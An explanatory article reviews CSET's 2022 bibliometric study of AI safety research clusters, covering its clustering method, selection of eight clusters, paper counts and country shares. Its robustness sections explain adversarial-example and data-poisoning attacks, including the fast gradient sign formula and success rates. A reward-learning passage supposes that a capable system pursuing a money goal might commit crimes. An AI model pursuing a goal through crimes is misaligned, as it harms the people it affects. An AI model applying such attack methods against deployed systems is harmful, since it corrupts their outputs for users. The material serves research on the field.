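# CSET's 2022 bibliometric map of AI safety research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning

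## What did the report set out to measure, and how does a map of scientific papers work?

AI safety research tries to find, prevent and limit unintended behaviour in AI systems. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a short statistical study, or "data brief", by Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya, uses citations between papers to look for this research in the world's scientific literature. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published it in February 2022. Toner was CSET's director of strategy, and Acharya was a former research analyst there.

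Toner and Acharya wanted to measure where AI safety work sits in practice within machine learning, how fast it grows, which countries produce it and which papers shaped it. Most accounts of AI safety list the problems and sort existing work under them, but Toner and Acharya used such lists only as a starting point. They then turned to the Map of Science, CSET's interactive map of research clusters, which are groups of papers that cite one another more than they cite papers in other groups. They ended with eight clusters containing 15,197 papers, and asked readers to treat the result as a first, exploratory look. That count depends on how they defined safety and, perhaps more than one would expect, on how an algorithm had already sorted the papers.

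### The three areas

The brief covers technical research only and leaves out legal, political and social work. Within that it looks for three kinds.

**Robustness** research deals with AI systems that seem to work well in general but fail in certain circumstances. A few harmless-looking stickers on a stop sign can make a machine learning system read it as a speed limit sign. The altered sign is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed to cause an error. The classic cases are photographs with changes too small for people to notice, such as one of a school bus that an image classifier confidently labelled an ostrich. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data instead. Adding mislabelled messages to a spam filter's training data, for example, can cause the filter to let spam through. Robustness also covers unintended failures, such as those that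 occur when a model is used in conditions unlike those it was trained on.

**Interpretability** research, also called explainability, aims to help people understand how a model works inside. When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the bank may not know which facts about the applicant led to the decision. The bank can look inside the model, but it would find millions or billions of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to turn those numbers into something a person can follow.

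In **reward learning**, a system has to work out what its objective should be, often by learning from people. Engineers normally write down the objective themselves, such as maximising the share of images the system labels correctly. That works when the measure closely tracks the goal, but sometimes it does not. For example, a capable system with the goal of maximising the money in a bank account might commit crimes to do it, according to *AI Fellowship*, a page of research topics for doctoral students from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving).

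Two techniques recur in this third area. In learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning, a robot tries to reproduce behaviour it observes, usually a person's. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers the goal behind the behaviour. If a kitchen robot watches someone carry full cups very slowly, it will carry cups slowly too if it imitates, but if it infers the goal, it may conclude that spilling is bad and fetch a tray. The second approach can therefore let a system outperform its teacher, but Open Philanthropy points out that it relies on a model of how people's actions relate to their values, and that a wrong model can lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour.

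Toner and Acharya derived this division from Open Philanthropy's list and from a 2018 post by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. The post's title lists specification, robustness and assurance, while Open Philanthropy's headings were reward learning, reliability and interpretability. Choosing "reward learning" over "specification" narrows the search, because reward learning is only one approach to specification, which CSET's series *Key Concepts in AI Safety* defines as ensuring that a system's behaviour matches its designer's intentions. Toner and Acharya did not mean the three areas to be exhaustive. The areas also include work that is not about safety. For example, a paper on teaching a factory robot by demonstration can count as reward learning even if its authors never considered safety.

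### From databases to a network

*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) describes how CSET built the clusters. CSET started with 382.8 million records, many of them duplicates, from Web of Science, Dimensions, Microsoft Academic Graph and the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large Chinese-language collection. It compared records on six features (title, abstract, year, authors' surnames, references and DOI, the standard identifier for a publication) and treated two records as the same paper if three of the six matched. It then merged records from the same year with nearly identical titles and abstracts. That left 237.6 million documents in what CSET calls its merged corpus. Toner and Acharya also list Papers With Code and arXiv, where researchers post papers before journal publication, as sources, so the corpus had evidently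 grown by the time they wrote.

A paper entered the first round of clustering only if it cited at least one other paper and at least one other paper cited it. About 55 million papers qualified, with 1.4 billion citation links among them, or roughly 25 per paper.

This filter raises the share of English titles from 67 percent of the deduplicated documents to 94 percent of the 55 million that remain, and lowers the share of Chinese titles from about 14 percent to about 7. Part of the reason may be that CNKI came without usable citation links. The team had to match reference strings to titles, and could match only about half of the non-Chinese references, compared with about 75 percent in Web of Science.

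### Drawing the groups

The team divided the network with the Leiden algorithm, introduced in *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018). The algorithm searches for the grouping with the highest modularity, a measure of how far the number of links inside groups exceeds the number expected by chance. The comparison with chance matters because a paper with thousands of citations will have links to almost any group.

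An invented network of six papers shows the arithmetic. Papers A, B and C are about adversarial examples, and all link to one another. Papers D, E and F are about robots that learn from demonstrations, and they also all link to one another. Paper D describes an attack on such a robot, so it also cites C. That makes seven links with fourteen ends, and each trio holds seven of the ends. If the ends paired up at random, about a quarter of the seven links (a half times a half), or 1.75, would fall inside a given trio, but each trio actually has three.

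| Grouping (invented example) | Links inside groups | Expected by chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C / D E F | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| A B / C D E F | 5 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| All six together | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Each paper alone | 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |

The division into two trios scores highest. The algorithm calculates the score by adding up L − γK²/4m over all groups, where L is the number of links inside a group, K the number of link ends its papers hold, and m the number of links in the whole network. Dividing the sum by m gives the modularity. In the table, γ, the resolution, is 1. Raising γ produces more, smaller groups. In the toy network, a single group of six scores highest when γ is below 2/7.

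No computer can try every grouping of 55 million papers, so the Leiden algorithm starts with each paper on its own and moves papers one at a time into groups that improve the score. It then splits groups whose parts are poorly connected, treats each resulting group as a single point, and repeats. The splitting step was new. The older Louvain algorithm lacks it, and in tests by Traag and colleagues left up to 25 percent of groups badly connected.

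Rahkovsky and colleagues tried 20 resolution settings and kept the one whose average cluster size came closest to their target of several hundred papers. A different target could have split or merged the clusters in which Toner and Acharya later found safety research.

The run produced about 224,000 groups. The team dissolved every group with fewer than 50 papers, because such groups were noisy and changed from one run to the next, and 126,915 clusters remained. It then assigned leftover papers to the clusters with which they shared the most links. These were papers from the dissolved groups, papers with references but no citations (or the reverse), and papers recently added to the databases. In the toy network, a new paper citing D, E and A would join the robot trio, because two of its three links lead there. Two such passes placed about 50 million papers, but about four million could not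 be placed because their links were too weak. The finished set held 104.9 million papers, about 830 per cluster.

This procedure is awkward for a young field because a safety topic with fewer than 50 well-connected papers could not have its own cluster, and its papers would be placed in a larger neighbouring one. Even above that size, modularity can hide small communities inside bigger ones, as Traag and colleagues note.

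In a separate step, a layout program draws the map by placing clusters with strong citation links near each other. A cluster's position does not affect which papers it contains.

### Which clusters are about AI?

CSET could not tell a paper's subject from citation links, so it needed another way to identify which clusters concern AI. In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) trained a classifier on the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers, which carry subject tags chosen by their authors and reviewed by editors. They used SciBERT, a language model already trained on a large body of scientific text. The classifier learns what researchers themselves tag as AI, so nobody has to keep a list of AI terms up to date.

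An English-language paper counts as AI if the classifier predicts that it would have one of four arXiv tags: artificial intelligence, multiagent systems, or one of two machine learning tags. The team identified Chinese-language AI papers by searching for relevant terms. They assumed that no English-language paper from before 2010 was about AI, which lowers the measured share of AI papers in clusters with a long history.

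In a test on arXiv papers held back from training, 83 percent of the papers the classifier flagged had an AI tag, and it found 85 percent of all the papers that had one. A list of 100 search terms found only 43 percent. The classifier's scores somewhat overstate the accuracy of the map's label, because Dunham and colleagues tested a wider definition of AI that included computer vision, language processing and robotics, and they used papers from arXiv, where the training papers also came from. A separate model for the machine learning tags alone found only 47 percent of the papers it should have.

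A cluster counts as an "AI cluster" when more than 50 percent of its papers have the AI label. Rahkovsky and colleagues counted 600 such clusters with at least 20 papers from the latest year. Toner and Acharya applied the same 50 percent threshold to their safety clusters, in addition to a keyword search and screening by hand.

### Can a cluster stand in for a topic?

The main evidence on the quality of the clusters comes from review articles. Klavans and Boyack (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, proposed judging clusters by how well they keep together the references of papers that cite at least 100 others. They reasoned that someone who writes such a paper is usually surveying one coherent subject. By this test, grouping papers by direct citation, as CSET did, worked better than grouping them by the references they share or by how often later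 papers cite them together.

Rahkovsky and colleagues ran a version of the test with 1.6 million papers that had between 100 and 1,000 references. They used trial clusterings of papers from 2005 to 2014, 2015 or 2016, not the finished map. On average, about 24 percent of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review.

That is far more than chance, which would give well under one percent with so many clusters, so the clusters do reflect real structure. But about three quarters of the papers an expert cited on a subject were in other clusters. Some of this is harmless, since a review of adversarial examples will also cite general work on image recognition. The test cannot separate such background reading from papers on the subject that the algorithm put in other clusters.

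The second kind is probably common. Bascur, Verberne and colleagues explain in *Which topics are best represented by science maps?* (2024) that a paper usually has several topics but gets only one cluster. Paper D in the toy network is as much about attacks as about robots, but the algorithm puts it in the robot cluster. In their study of 2.9 million biomedical papers, diseases and organisms were among the kinds of topic that clusters captured best, and information science was among those they captured worst. That ranking may not hold for machine learning, a very different field, but limiting each paper to one cluster should cause the same problem there. Toner and Acharya give the example of a reward learning paper that uses deep reinforcement learning. It may sit in a general cluster on deep reinforcement learning, where their method would miss it.

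Chance also affects which cluster a paper joins, because the algorithm makes some of its moves at random. The 24 percent average hardly changed between trial runs, but many papers can switch clusters without changing the average much. When Rahkovsky and colleagues tested their forecasts of cluster growth, the accuracy score stayed between 0.16 and 0.19 for all clusters but ranged from 0.08 to 0.43 for AI clusters. They attributed the wider range mainly to changes in the composition of AI clusters from run to run.

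CSET no longer clusters papers by citations alone. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), the CSET team that maintains the map, explains in *Big changes to the Map of Science* that some old clusters grouped papers on very different subjects simply because one cited another. Since December 2025, the map has also used similarities between papers' titles and abstracts. The nearly 92,000 new clusters do not correspond one to one with the old ones.

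The brief's 15,197 papers therefore include some that have nothing to do with safety and leave out safety papers in other clusters. Toner and Acharya could estimate how many papers were unrelated by reading a sample from each cluster, but they had no comparable way to estimate how many safety papers they had missed.

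## How did the authors decide which clusters counted as AI safety?

Toner and Acharya chose their eight clusters in four steps. They drew up a list of search terms, used it to find 42 clusters in the map, cut those to 13 by reading titles, and cut the 13 to eight by reading random samples of papers. They expected the first two steps to include too many clusters and relied on the last two to remove most of them. The search terms are the weak point, because no later step can bring back a cluster they missed.

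### The search terms

The terms come from three overviews of AI safety and the papers those overviews cite. Two of them, the DeepMind post and Open Philanthropy's list, also supplied the division into three areas. The third is *AGI Safety Literature Review* by Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), a survey of work on artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of tasks). Everitt and colleagues compared several research agendas and listed the problems that recur in them, including how to give a system the right goals, how to keep it from making fatal mistakes while it learns, and corrigibility, or whether it will cooperate when people try to fix a mistake in its design.

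These are insiders' accounts of the field. Open Philanthropy warns that its list "should not be mistaken for a literature review" and that it probably over-represents recent papers, deep learning, and authors its compilers had talked to.

Toner and Acharya ended up with 25 terms (an asterisk stands for any ending):

| Heading | Search terms |
|---|---|
| Robustness | adversarial learning, adversarial example, machine learning security, safe exploration, safety margin, error correction, graceful degradation, failsafe (in three spellings) |
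| Interpretability | interpretab\*, explainab\*, transparency |
| Reward learning | corrigibility, human feedback, imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning, reward learning, scalable supervision, specification gaming, value learning, wireheading |
| General | artificial general intelligence, superintelligence, AI alignment |

The list leaves out "robustness" and "AI safety". Toner and Acharya dropped terms they thought too broad for a search, and later work at CSET suggests that single words like "robustness" and "safety" are poor search terms. *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023) found AI papers that use "robustness" in 8,758 clusters and "safety" in 9,120. *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023) looked at the 50 most-cited AI papers from 2021 that mention safety. About half were about using AI to make something else safer,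 for example by detecting whether people are wearing safety helmets.

Toner and Acharya's decision to drop "distributional shift" is harder to defend. The term refers to a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used. They left it out because it appears in many areas of machine learning. But failure in unfamiliar conditions is a large part of what they meant by robustness, and no other term on the list names it directly. They also kept "error correction", which is very broad too, since it can refer to repairing spelling mistakes or recovering damaged data. They later had to remove some clusters by hand, including ones on spelling correction that this term probably brought in.

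Omitting a relevant term is a worse error than including one that is too broad, because the omission can exclude a whole cluster, while the broad term adds some reading time. The brief reports that adversarial examples dominate robustness research. A list with several terms for attacks and none for distributional shift would tend to produce that result even if the literature were more balanced.

Toner and Acharya also ran some searches with Chinese translations of the terms and found no further clusters. They concluded that Chinese researchers either publish this work in English or cite enough English-language papers to end up in the same clusters. But CSET could match only some of the references in its Chinese-language source, so some Chinese papers may instead have had too few links to form a cluster that a search could find.

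### From 42 clusters to 13

A cluster passed the second step if at least 5 percent of its papers contained one of the terms and at least 50 percent were AI papers. The 5 percent threshold is very low. In the smallest cluster that later made the shortlist, 17 of the 339 papers would be enough to meet it. The low threshold gives the method its advantage over an ordinary keyword search, because it lets in clusters whose authors mostly use other words for the same subject.

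For each of the 42 clusters, Toner and Acharya then read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from the previous five years: the ten most-cited papers, ten "core" papers and up to ten reviews. Core papers are those with the most citation links to the rest of the cluster. ETO's *Documentation* for the current map treats any paper with 100 to 1,000 references as a review.

This step removed 29 clusters, including some on visual navigation and electronic health records. The brief does not list them all, so readers cannot check each decision. A cluster could contain a large minority of safety papers that its prominent titles don't reflect, but such a cluster would often have failed the next step anyway.

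### Reading the samples

Toner and Acharya drew random samples of papers with English titles and abstracts from each of the 13 remaining clusters and judged whether each paper was relevant to the safety area in question. They used the share of relevant papers as the cluster's relevance estimate and discarded clusters below 40 percent.

Toner and Acharya chose sample sizes that would give a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points. They don't state the sizes in the brief, but we can estimate them from that margin. The standard formula is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.10², where p is the true share of relevant papers. Since p isn't known in advance, it is set to 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample, which gives 96 papers. A small cluster needs fewer because the sample makes up a larger share of it. For a cluster of N papers, the corrected size is n / (1 + (n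 − 1)/N). This gives about 95 papers for the largest of the eight chosen clusters and about 80 for the smallest. If they followed this rule throughout, they judged roughly 1,100 papers across the 13 clusters.

| Cluster | Contents | Relevance estimate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robustness** | | | |
| #3735 | Adversarial examples | 96% | Yes |
| #48621 | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and related attacks | 82% | Yes |
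| #83739 | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 79% | Yes |
| **Interpretability** | | | |
| #9891 | Making models easier to interpret, especially neural networks | 86% | Yes |
| #17893 | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 79% | Yes |
| #48185 | Data visualisation and interactive tools | 28% | No |
| #76510 | Human-robot interaction, including robot movements that people can predict | 16% | No |
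| #112039 | Natural language processing | 16% | No |
| #86537 | No clear theme | 15% | No |
| #118744 | Disentanglement | 12% | No |
| **Reward learning** | | | |
| #5424 | Robots that learn from people and work with them | 68% | Yes |
| #24156 | Inverse reinforcement learning and learning from feedback | 81% or 56% | Yes |
| #78510 | People training robots by teaching and feedback | 62% or 59% | Yes |

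Any cut-off between 28 and 56 percent would have picked the same eight clusters, so the seemingly arbitrary choice of 40 percent made little difference. The highest discarded cluster had 28 percent, and the lowest chosen one had 56 percent on the lower of its two figures.

The margin of error matters little here too. It is also a worst-case figure, and for cluster #3735, at 96 percent, the real margin is closer to four points. The margin doesn't account for doubt about whether a paper is relevant, and the brief reports no second reader or measure of agreement.

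That doubt was greatest in interpretability, where all five discarded clusters come from. Toner and Acharya said relevance was far more of a judgement call there than in robustness. Disentanglement research, for instance, tries to train models whose internal representations correspond to real-world concepts. This makes the models easier to interpret, but researchers often pursue disentanglement for other reasons. The language cluster mixes work on improving performance with work on how neural networks represent language, and Toner and Acharya could not clearly separate the two. They described its 16 percent as especially tentative. Including both clusters would add 887 papers, or about 18 percent, to the interpretability total.

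### Learning from demonstrations

For reward learning, Toner and Acharya looked for research in which a system learns or infers a reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour. They left out more traditional work on human-robot interaction, such as how to design a robot's facial expressions. They included learning from demonstrations, though they were especially unsure about it. A robot that merely copies a movement has not inferred a goal, so strictly speaking such work does not fit their definition, and much of the work they saw did not seem to aim at richer reward functions.

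Learning from demonstrations makes up most of #5424, the largest of the three reward learning clusters. When papers on this topic count as relevant, 68 percent of the cluster is relevant. If they make up more than half of the cluster, fewer than 18 percent of its papers would be relevant without counting them. The cluster would then fall below the 40 percent cutoff, which would remove 2,252 of the area's 4,039 papers. The real drop would be smaller because some of the demonstration papers also infer goals, but a large share of them would have to do so to keep the cluster above the cutoff.

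The brief also gives inconsistent relevance figures for two clusters. Its main text puts #24156 at 81 percent relevant, but its appendix puts it at 56 percent. For #78510, the figures are 62 and 59 percent. A second sample could easily explain the 3-point gap, but it is a poor explanation for the 25-point gap, because two random samples of about 90 papers from the same cluster would differ by that much less than once in a thousand tries.

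Toner and Acharya don't explain why the brief gives two values for #24156. Perhaps they reclassified some papers and updated only one table. If they did so because of their doubts about learning from demonstrations, #5424 should have changed the most, but it has 68 percent in both places. Both values for #24156 pass the 40 percent rule, so the cluster still qualifies, but it contains either about 1,100 relevant papers or about 760.

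### The cluster on AI risk

Toner and Acharya noticed another cluster, #54141, on the idea of AI safety itself. Its 1,268 papers cover AI risk, superintelligence, the philosophy of intelligence and the future of AI, and include a small amount of technical safety research. They estimated that 41 percent of the papers were relevant, which would have been just enough to pass the last step. They described the cluster in an appendix but left it out of the count because fewer than half of its papers were AI papers.

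Its most-cited work by far is Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a popular book that predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence within a few decades. The second is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), in which Dario Amodei and colleagues tried to turn philosophical worries about AI into technical problems for machine learning researchers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) follow.

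CSET's method of labelling AI papers explains much of this exclusion. A classifier trained on arXiv tags could easily miss a philosophical essay about superintelligence, and the 2010 cut-off for English-language papers rules out two of the four most-cited works. Clusters that pass the 50 percent rule are nearly all computer science. CSET's *Locating AI Research in the Map of Science* (2021) puts the share at 95 percent for clusters with 50 to 75 percent AI papers, and at 99 percent for those with more. It describes clusters with 25 to 50 percent AI papers as cross-disciplinary research "with significant AI contributions", so CSET could have used a lower threshold.

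The rule is reasonable for a study of technical research. With 41 percent of its papers relevant, the excluded cluster would have added only about 520 relevant papers. But the rule also excluded "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a technical paper by and for AI researchers, from the brief's 15,197 papers, because the algorithm had placed it in that cluster with work by Kurzweil and Bostrom.

### A second search of the same map

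In 2023 Toney and Probasco searched the map for "trustworthy AI", a broader idea that also includes privacy and fairness. They took 13 keywords from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. These were common words such as "safety", "security" and "robustness", whereas Toner and Acharya had used specific phrases. Toney and Probasco required the keywords in at least 25 percent of a cluster's papers, compared with Toner and Acharya's 5 percent, and found 18 clusters.

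The clusters had new numbers by then, because CSET had rebuilt the map in August 2021. For each of its clusters, the brief lists a successor, the most similar cluster in the rebuilt map, so the two lists can still be compared. Four of the eight successors are among the 18, namely all three robustness clusters (#2381, #26042 and #32715) and the main interpretability cluster (#5109). In each of the four, 41 to 52 percent of the papers use at least one of the keywords.

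This is fairly good support for those four choices, since a different list of words and a much higher threshold led to the same areas of the map. It is weaker than a fully independent check, because both searches relied on CSET's clusters and would miss papers scattered elsewhere in the map. The successor of the cluster on decision rules, #15771, is missing from the 18, possibly because its authors write about extracting rules more often than about interpretability. The reward learning clusters are missing too, but none of the 13 keywords concerned learning objectives, so their absence isn't evidence for or against Toner and Acharya's choices there.

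In a fifth, more awkward match, cluster #71862 is the successor of #86537, which Toner and Acharya had discarded because they could not identify a theme. The old cluster included papers on negotiation, English classes and reviews of completed exercises. Two years later, the key phrases that CSET's software extracted from the successor included "explainable reinforcement learning" and "explainable artificial intelligence", and 34 percent of its papers used one of the keywords. Toner and Acharya may still have judged the old cluster correctly, because a successor is only the closest match, and the rebuild could have gathered papers on explanation that the old map had mixed with other subjects.

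Two more of the 18 clusters would fit the brief's idea of robustness but do not appear among its shortlisted clusters or their successors. One, #65376, is about adversarial attacks on systems that process text. Papers on that subject would often contain "adversarial example", so the most likely explanation is that the old map had no separate cluster for them. The other, #15989, is about estimating how uncertain a model's predictions are. None of the brief's robustness terms describes that work well, so the search may have missed it. Most of the remaining 11 clusters concern privacy, fairness, or attacks on face and iris recognition. Research on those attacks could arguably count as robustness research too.

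*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) selects papers individually rather than by cluster. Its authors searched conference papers for 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model decide whether each matching paper belonged, and kept 6,442. This method doesn't miss safety papers because they were put in the wrong cluster, but it does miss every relevant paper that uses none of the keywords, which Toner and Acharya hoped clusters would catch.

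### Can anyone repeat the selection?

The brief's search can't be expected to find the same eight clusters on today's map. The map was rebuilt in August 2021, after Toner and Acharya had identified their clusters but before they published, so the brief gives two sets of numbers. Its relevance estimates apply only to the old clusters, from which the authors drew their sample. The successor clusters contained similar but not identical groups of papers.

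The map changed again in late 2023. ETO's *Introducing latest Map of Science enhancements* announced new data sources and the loss of CNKI, so a new search would cover fewer Chinese papers. Toney and Probasco counted more than 120,000 clusters that July, but CSET (2023) reported just over 85,000 in December. This suggests that CSET had recomputed the clusters. The same update added a filter that finds clusters by their share of AI safety papers, using a trained model instead of a list of search terms.

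The brief's successor numbers stopped being reliable in December 2025, when ETO introduced clusters based on text as well as citations.

The current clusters are more stable. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the research cluster dataset, the team runs the algorithm five times and ignores citation links between papers that land in the same cluster in fewer than three of the runs. On average, fewer than 1 percent of papers now switch clusters from one run to the next. ETO also released the cluster data for download in July 2026, according to its *Documentation* for the new dataset. Outsiders can therefore check a selection made from the current map, but not the brief's selection, because the brief lists neither its 15,197 papers nor the ones its authors sampled.

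## How large were the three literatures, how fast did they grow, and which countries led?

Toner and Acharya counted 6,154 papers on robustness, 5,004 on interpretability and 4,039 on reward learning.

| Cluster | Subject | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| **Robustness** | | **6,154** |
| #3735 | Adversarial examples | 4,406 |
| #48621 | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and related attacks | 967 |
| #83739 | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 |
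| **Interpretability** | | **5,004** |
| #9891 | Making models easier to interpret, especially neural networks | 3,521 |
| #17893 | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 |
| **Reward learning** | | **4,039** |
| #5424 | Robots that learn from people and work with them | 2,252 |
| #24156 | Inverse reinforcement learning and learning from feedback | 1,352 |
| #78510 | People training robots by teaching and feedback | 435 |
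| **All eight** | | **15,197** |

Multiplying each count by the cluster's relevance estimate leaves roughly 5,600 papers on robustness, 4,200 on interpretability and between 2,500 and 2,900 on reward learning. This makes the robustness literature about twice the size of the reward learning literature, rather than one and a half times as in the unadjusted counts.

The main cluster on adversarial examples, #3735, holds about 72 percent of the robustness papers, and the other two robustness clusters also include some work on the subject. Cluster #9891 holds 70 percent of the interpretability papers but covers a range of techniques.

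To show growth, Toner and Acharya charted the papers in each area by year and region. They didn't print the numbers, so the charts show the shape of each curve and the order of the regions but no percentages. The curves also count earlier papers using a single, later grouping of the literature. ETO warns that the map is a snapshot and can't show how fields branched or merged, so early work that the algorithm put in other clusters would be missing from the start of a curve.

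### Robustness

The robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014. Output grew slowly from about 2015 and much faster from around 2017. American and Chinese output both rose quickly between 2018 and 2020, with the United States still clearly ahead. EU output grew at almost the same rate as output from the rest of the world.

The two most-cited papers appeared just before this growth. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a classifier f give a particular wrong label l, so that f(x + r) = l, with every pixel still in its valid range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an optimisation program that penalised both large changes and failure to produce l.

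They found a barely visible change that caused an error for every image they tried, on every network they studied. For one small network tested on handwritten digits, changes with an average size of 0.058 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5 percent of images, so the direction of a change evidently mattered far more than its size.

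Some of the altered images also fooled separately trained networks. Between 7 and 20 percent of the digits altered to fool one of two similar networks also fooled the other, depending on which network they were made for. An attacker may therefore not need access to the target network.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so changing the input x by η changes the output w·x by w·η, where w is the list of weights. Suppose an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. The output then rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With invented values of ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the output rises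 by about 0.8 for a model with 784 inputs and by 150 for one with 150,000 inputs, although no single input changes by more than 0.01 in either case.

For a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the network's error J, which measures how the error changes with each input. Their formula, η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ), needs one gradient calculation per image, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had needed a whole optimisation. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Training a network of the same kind on altered images cut its error rate to 17.9 percent, but its confidence in its wrong answers was still very high.

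The attack was more successful than the linear explanation for it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper that tested the explanation, found that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. An image and its altered version also lay in different linear regions of the network, which the paper presents as refuting the explanation's basic assumption. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, since a function can have many linear pieces and still be close to linear overall. Work on the problem continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing it.

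Goodfellow and colleagues' paper had more than 6,000 citations when Toner and Acharya wrote. Even if all 4,406 papers in the main cluster cited it, about 1,600 citations would have to come from papers outside the cluster. Some of those papers probably mention adversarial examples only in passing, but others may be robustness research that the count missed.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research also grew rapidly in the second half of the 2010s. The United States led, with the EU a close second and China much further behind. Toney and Probasco later found that the successors of the main interpretability and adversarial examples clusters both grew strongly from about 2017. Their finding supports the timing, although their data came from the same CSET corpus.

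*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) has more than twice as many citations as any other paper in the interpretability clusters. Zeiler and Fergus studied networks that recognise images by passing them through a series of layers. Each layer contains feature maps, grids of numbers showing how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. To see what had triggered one of those numbers, they set all the others in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, back to pixels. To reverse the operation that keeps only the largest value in each small region, they recorded where each of those values had been.

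The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures, the fourth to features such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. One feature map in the fifth layer responded to photographs that seemed to have little in common, but the visualisation showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. In another test, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the images. When it covered a Pomeranian's face but not the dog's ball, the network's classification changed to "tennis ball".

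Zeiler and Fergus also used the visualisations to find faults in a leading image classifier. They fixed the faults by using smaller filters, moved across the image in smaller steps, and the new network was more accurate. They wanted to understand networks largely to improve them without trial and error. Some later papers may therefore cite their paper for the better classifier, which would make the citation count a poor measure of interest in interpretability.

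A paper by Szegedy and colleagues, including Fergus, raises a problem for this kind of work. They collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit of a network, then did the same for random combinations of units. The images for the random combinations had just as much in common as those for the single unit. If this is right, a single unit has no special meaning, and a convincing visualisation of one may reveal less about the network than it seems to. The map lists the paper under robustness because it assigns each paper to only one cluster.

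Toney and Probasco's own list of influential papers looks quite different. They ranked papers by the number of references from their 18 clusters on trustworthy AI, and "Why Should I Trust You?", a paper on explaining the predictions of any classifier, came first. Szegedy and colleagues' paper came third, but those by Zeiler and Fergus and by Goodfellow and colleagues didn't make the top ten. These two are probably missing because their abstracts contain none of the keywords, while every paper on the list matches at least one. Szegedy and colleagues' paper seems to have qualified because its abstract describes what networks learn as "uninterpretable".

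### Reward learning

Reward learning research grew less sharply because it already had a steady output in the early 2010s. The United States led in this field too. The EU was second, but its output grew relatively little in recent years. China's output grew significantly between 2015 and 2019, and it reached third place among the brief's country groups.

The most-cited works are also older. "A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration", a 2009 review by Brenna Argall and colleagues, ranks first. It describes the choices designers must make about what information a robot takes from a demonstration and how the robot uses it. The next two are early papers on inverse reinforcement learning.

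Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked what reward function could explain optimal behaviour. They described all the reward functions that fit a given behaviour and gave three algorithms for choosing one. There are always many that fit. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, so observation alone can't determine what someone wants.

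Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to learn from an expert without knowing the true reward. Their example was driving, where it is hard to write down how to trade off everything a driver cares about. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for driving might include speed and distance from other cars. A learner that matches the expert's average on every feature then gets the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert on the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function.

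That is useful in robotics, but it only partly solves the safety problem of giving a system the right goal. A system that matches a driver's behaviour on ordinary roads may still have the wrong weights, which could matter in places the driver never went.

Toner and Acharya thought reward learning fit the label "AI safety" less well than robustness or interpretability did. All three reward learning clusters belong to research on human-robot interaction, and much of the work seemed to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. They knew of individual researchers who worked on reward learning because goals are hard to specify, but the clusters as a whole did not reflect that motive.

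### Country shares in a related study

Rahkovsky and colleagues give the percentages that the brief lacks, for a map of the same generation. They list 20 AI clusters they expected to grow extremely fast, and three match the brief's areas by subject. They don't give cluster numbers, so these may not be the same clusters. The label "adversarial neural networks" is also ambiguous because some image generators are called adversarial networks, though the list has a separate entry for those.

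| Share of papers with an author from | US | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable machine learning | 32% | 32% | 9% |
| Adversarial neural networks | 36% | 15% | 24% |
| Imitation learning | 44% | 22% | 9% |
| All 600 large AI clusters | 18% | 18% | 34% |

The last row comes from dividing each region's papers by the 1,032,850 papers in those clusters. Fast-growing clusters are a fairer comparison because all three literatures belong to that group, but the shares are similar, at 21 percent for the United States, 16 percent for the EU and 37 percent for China.

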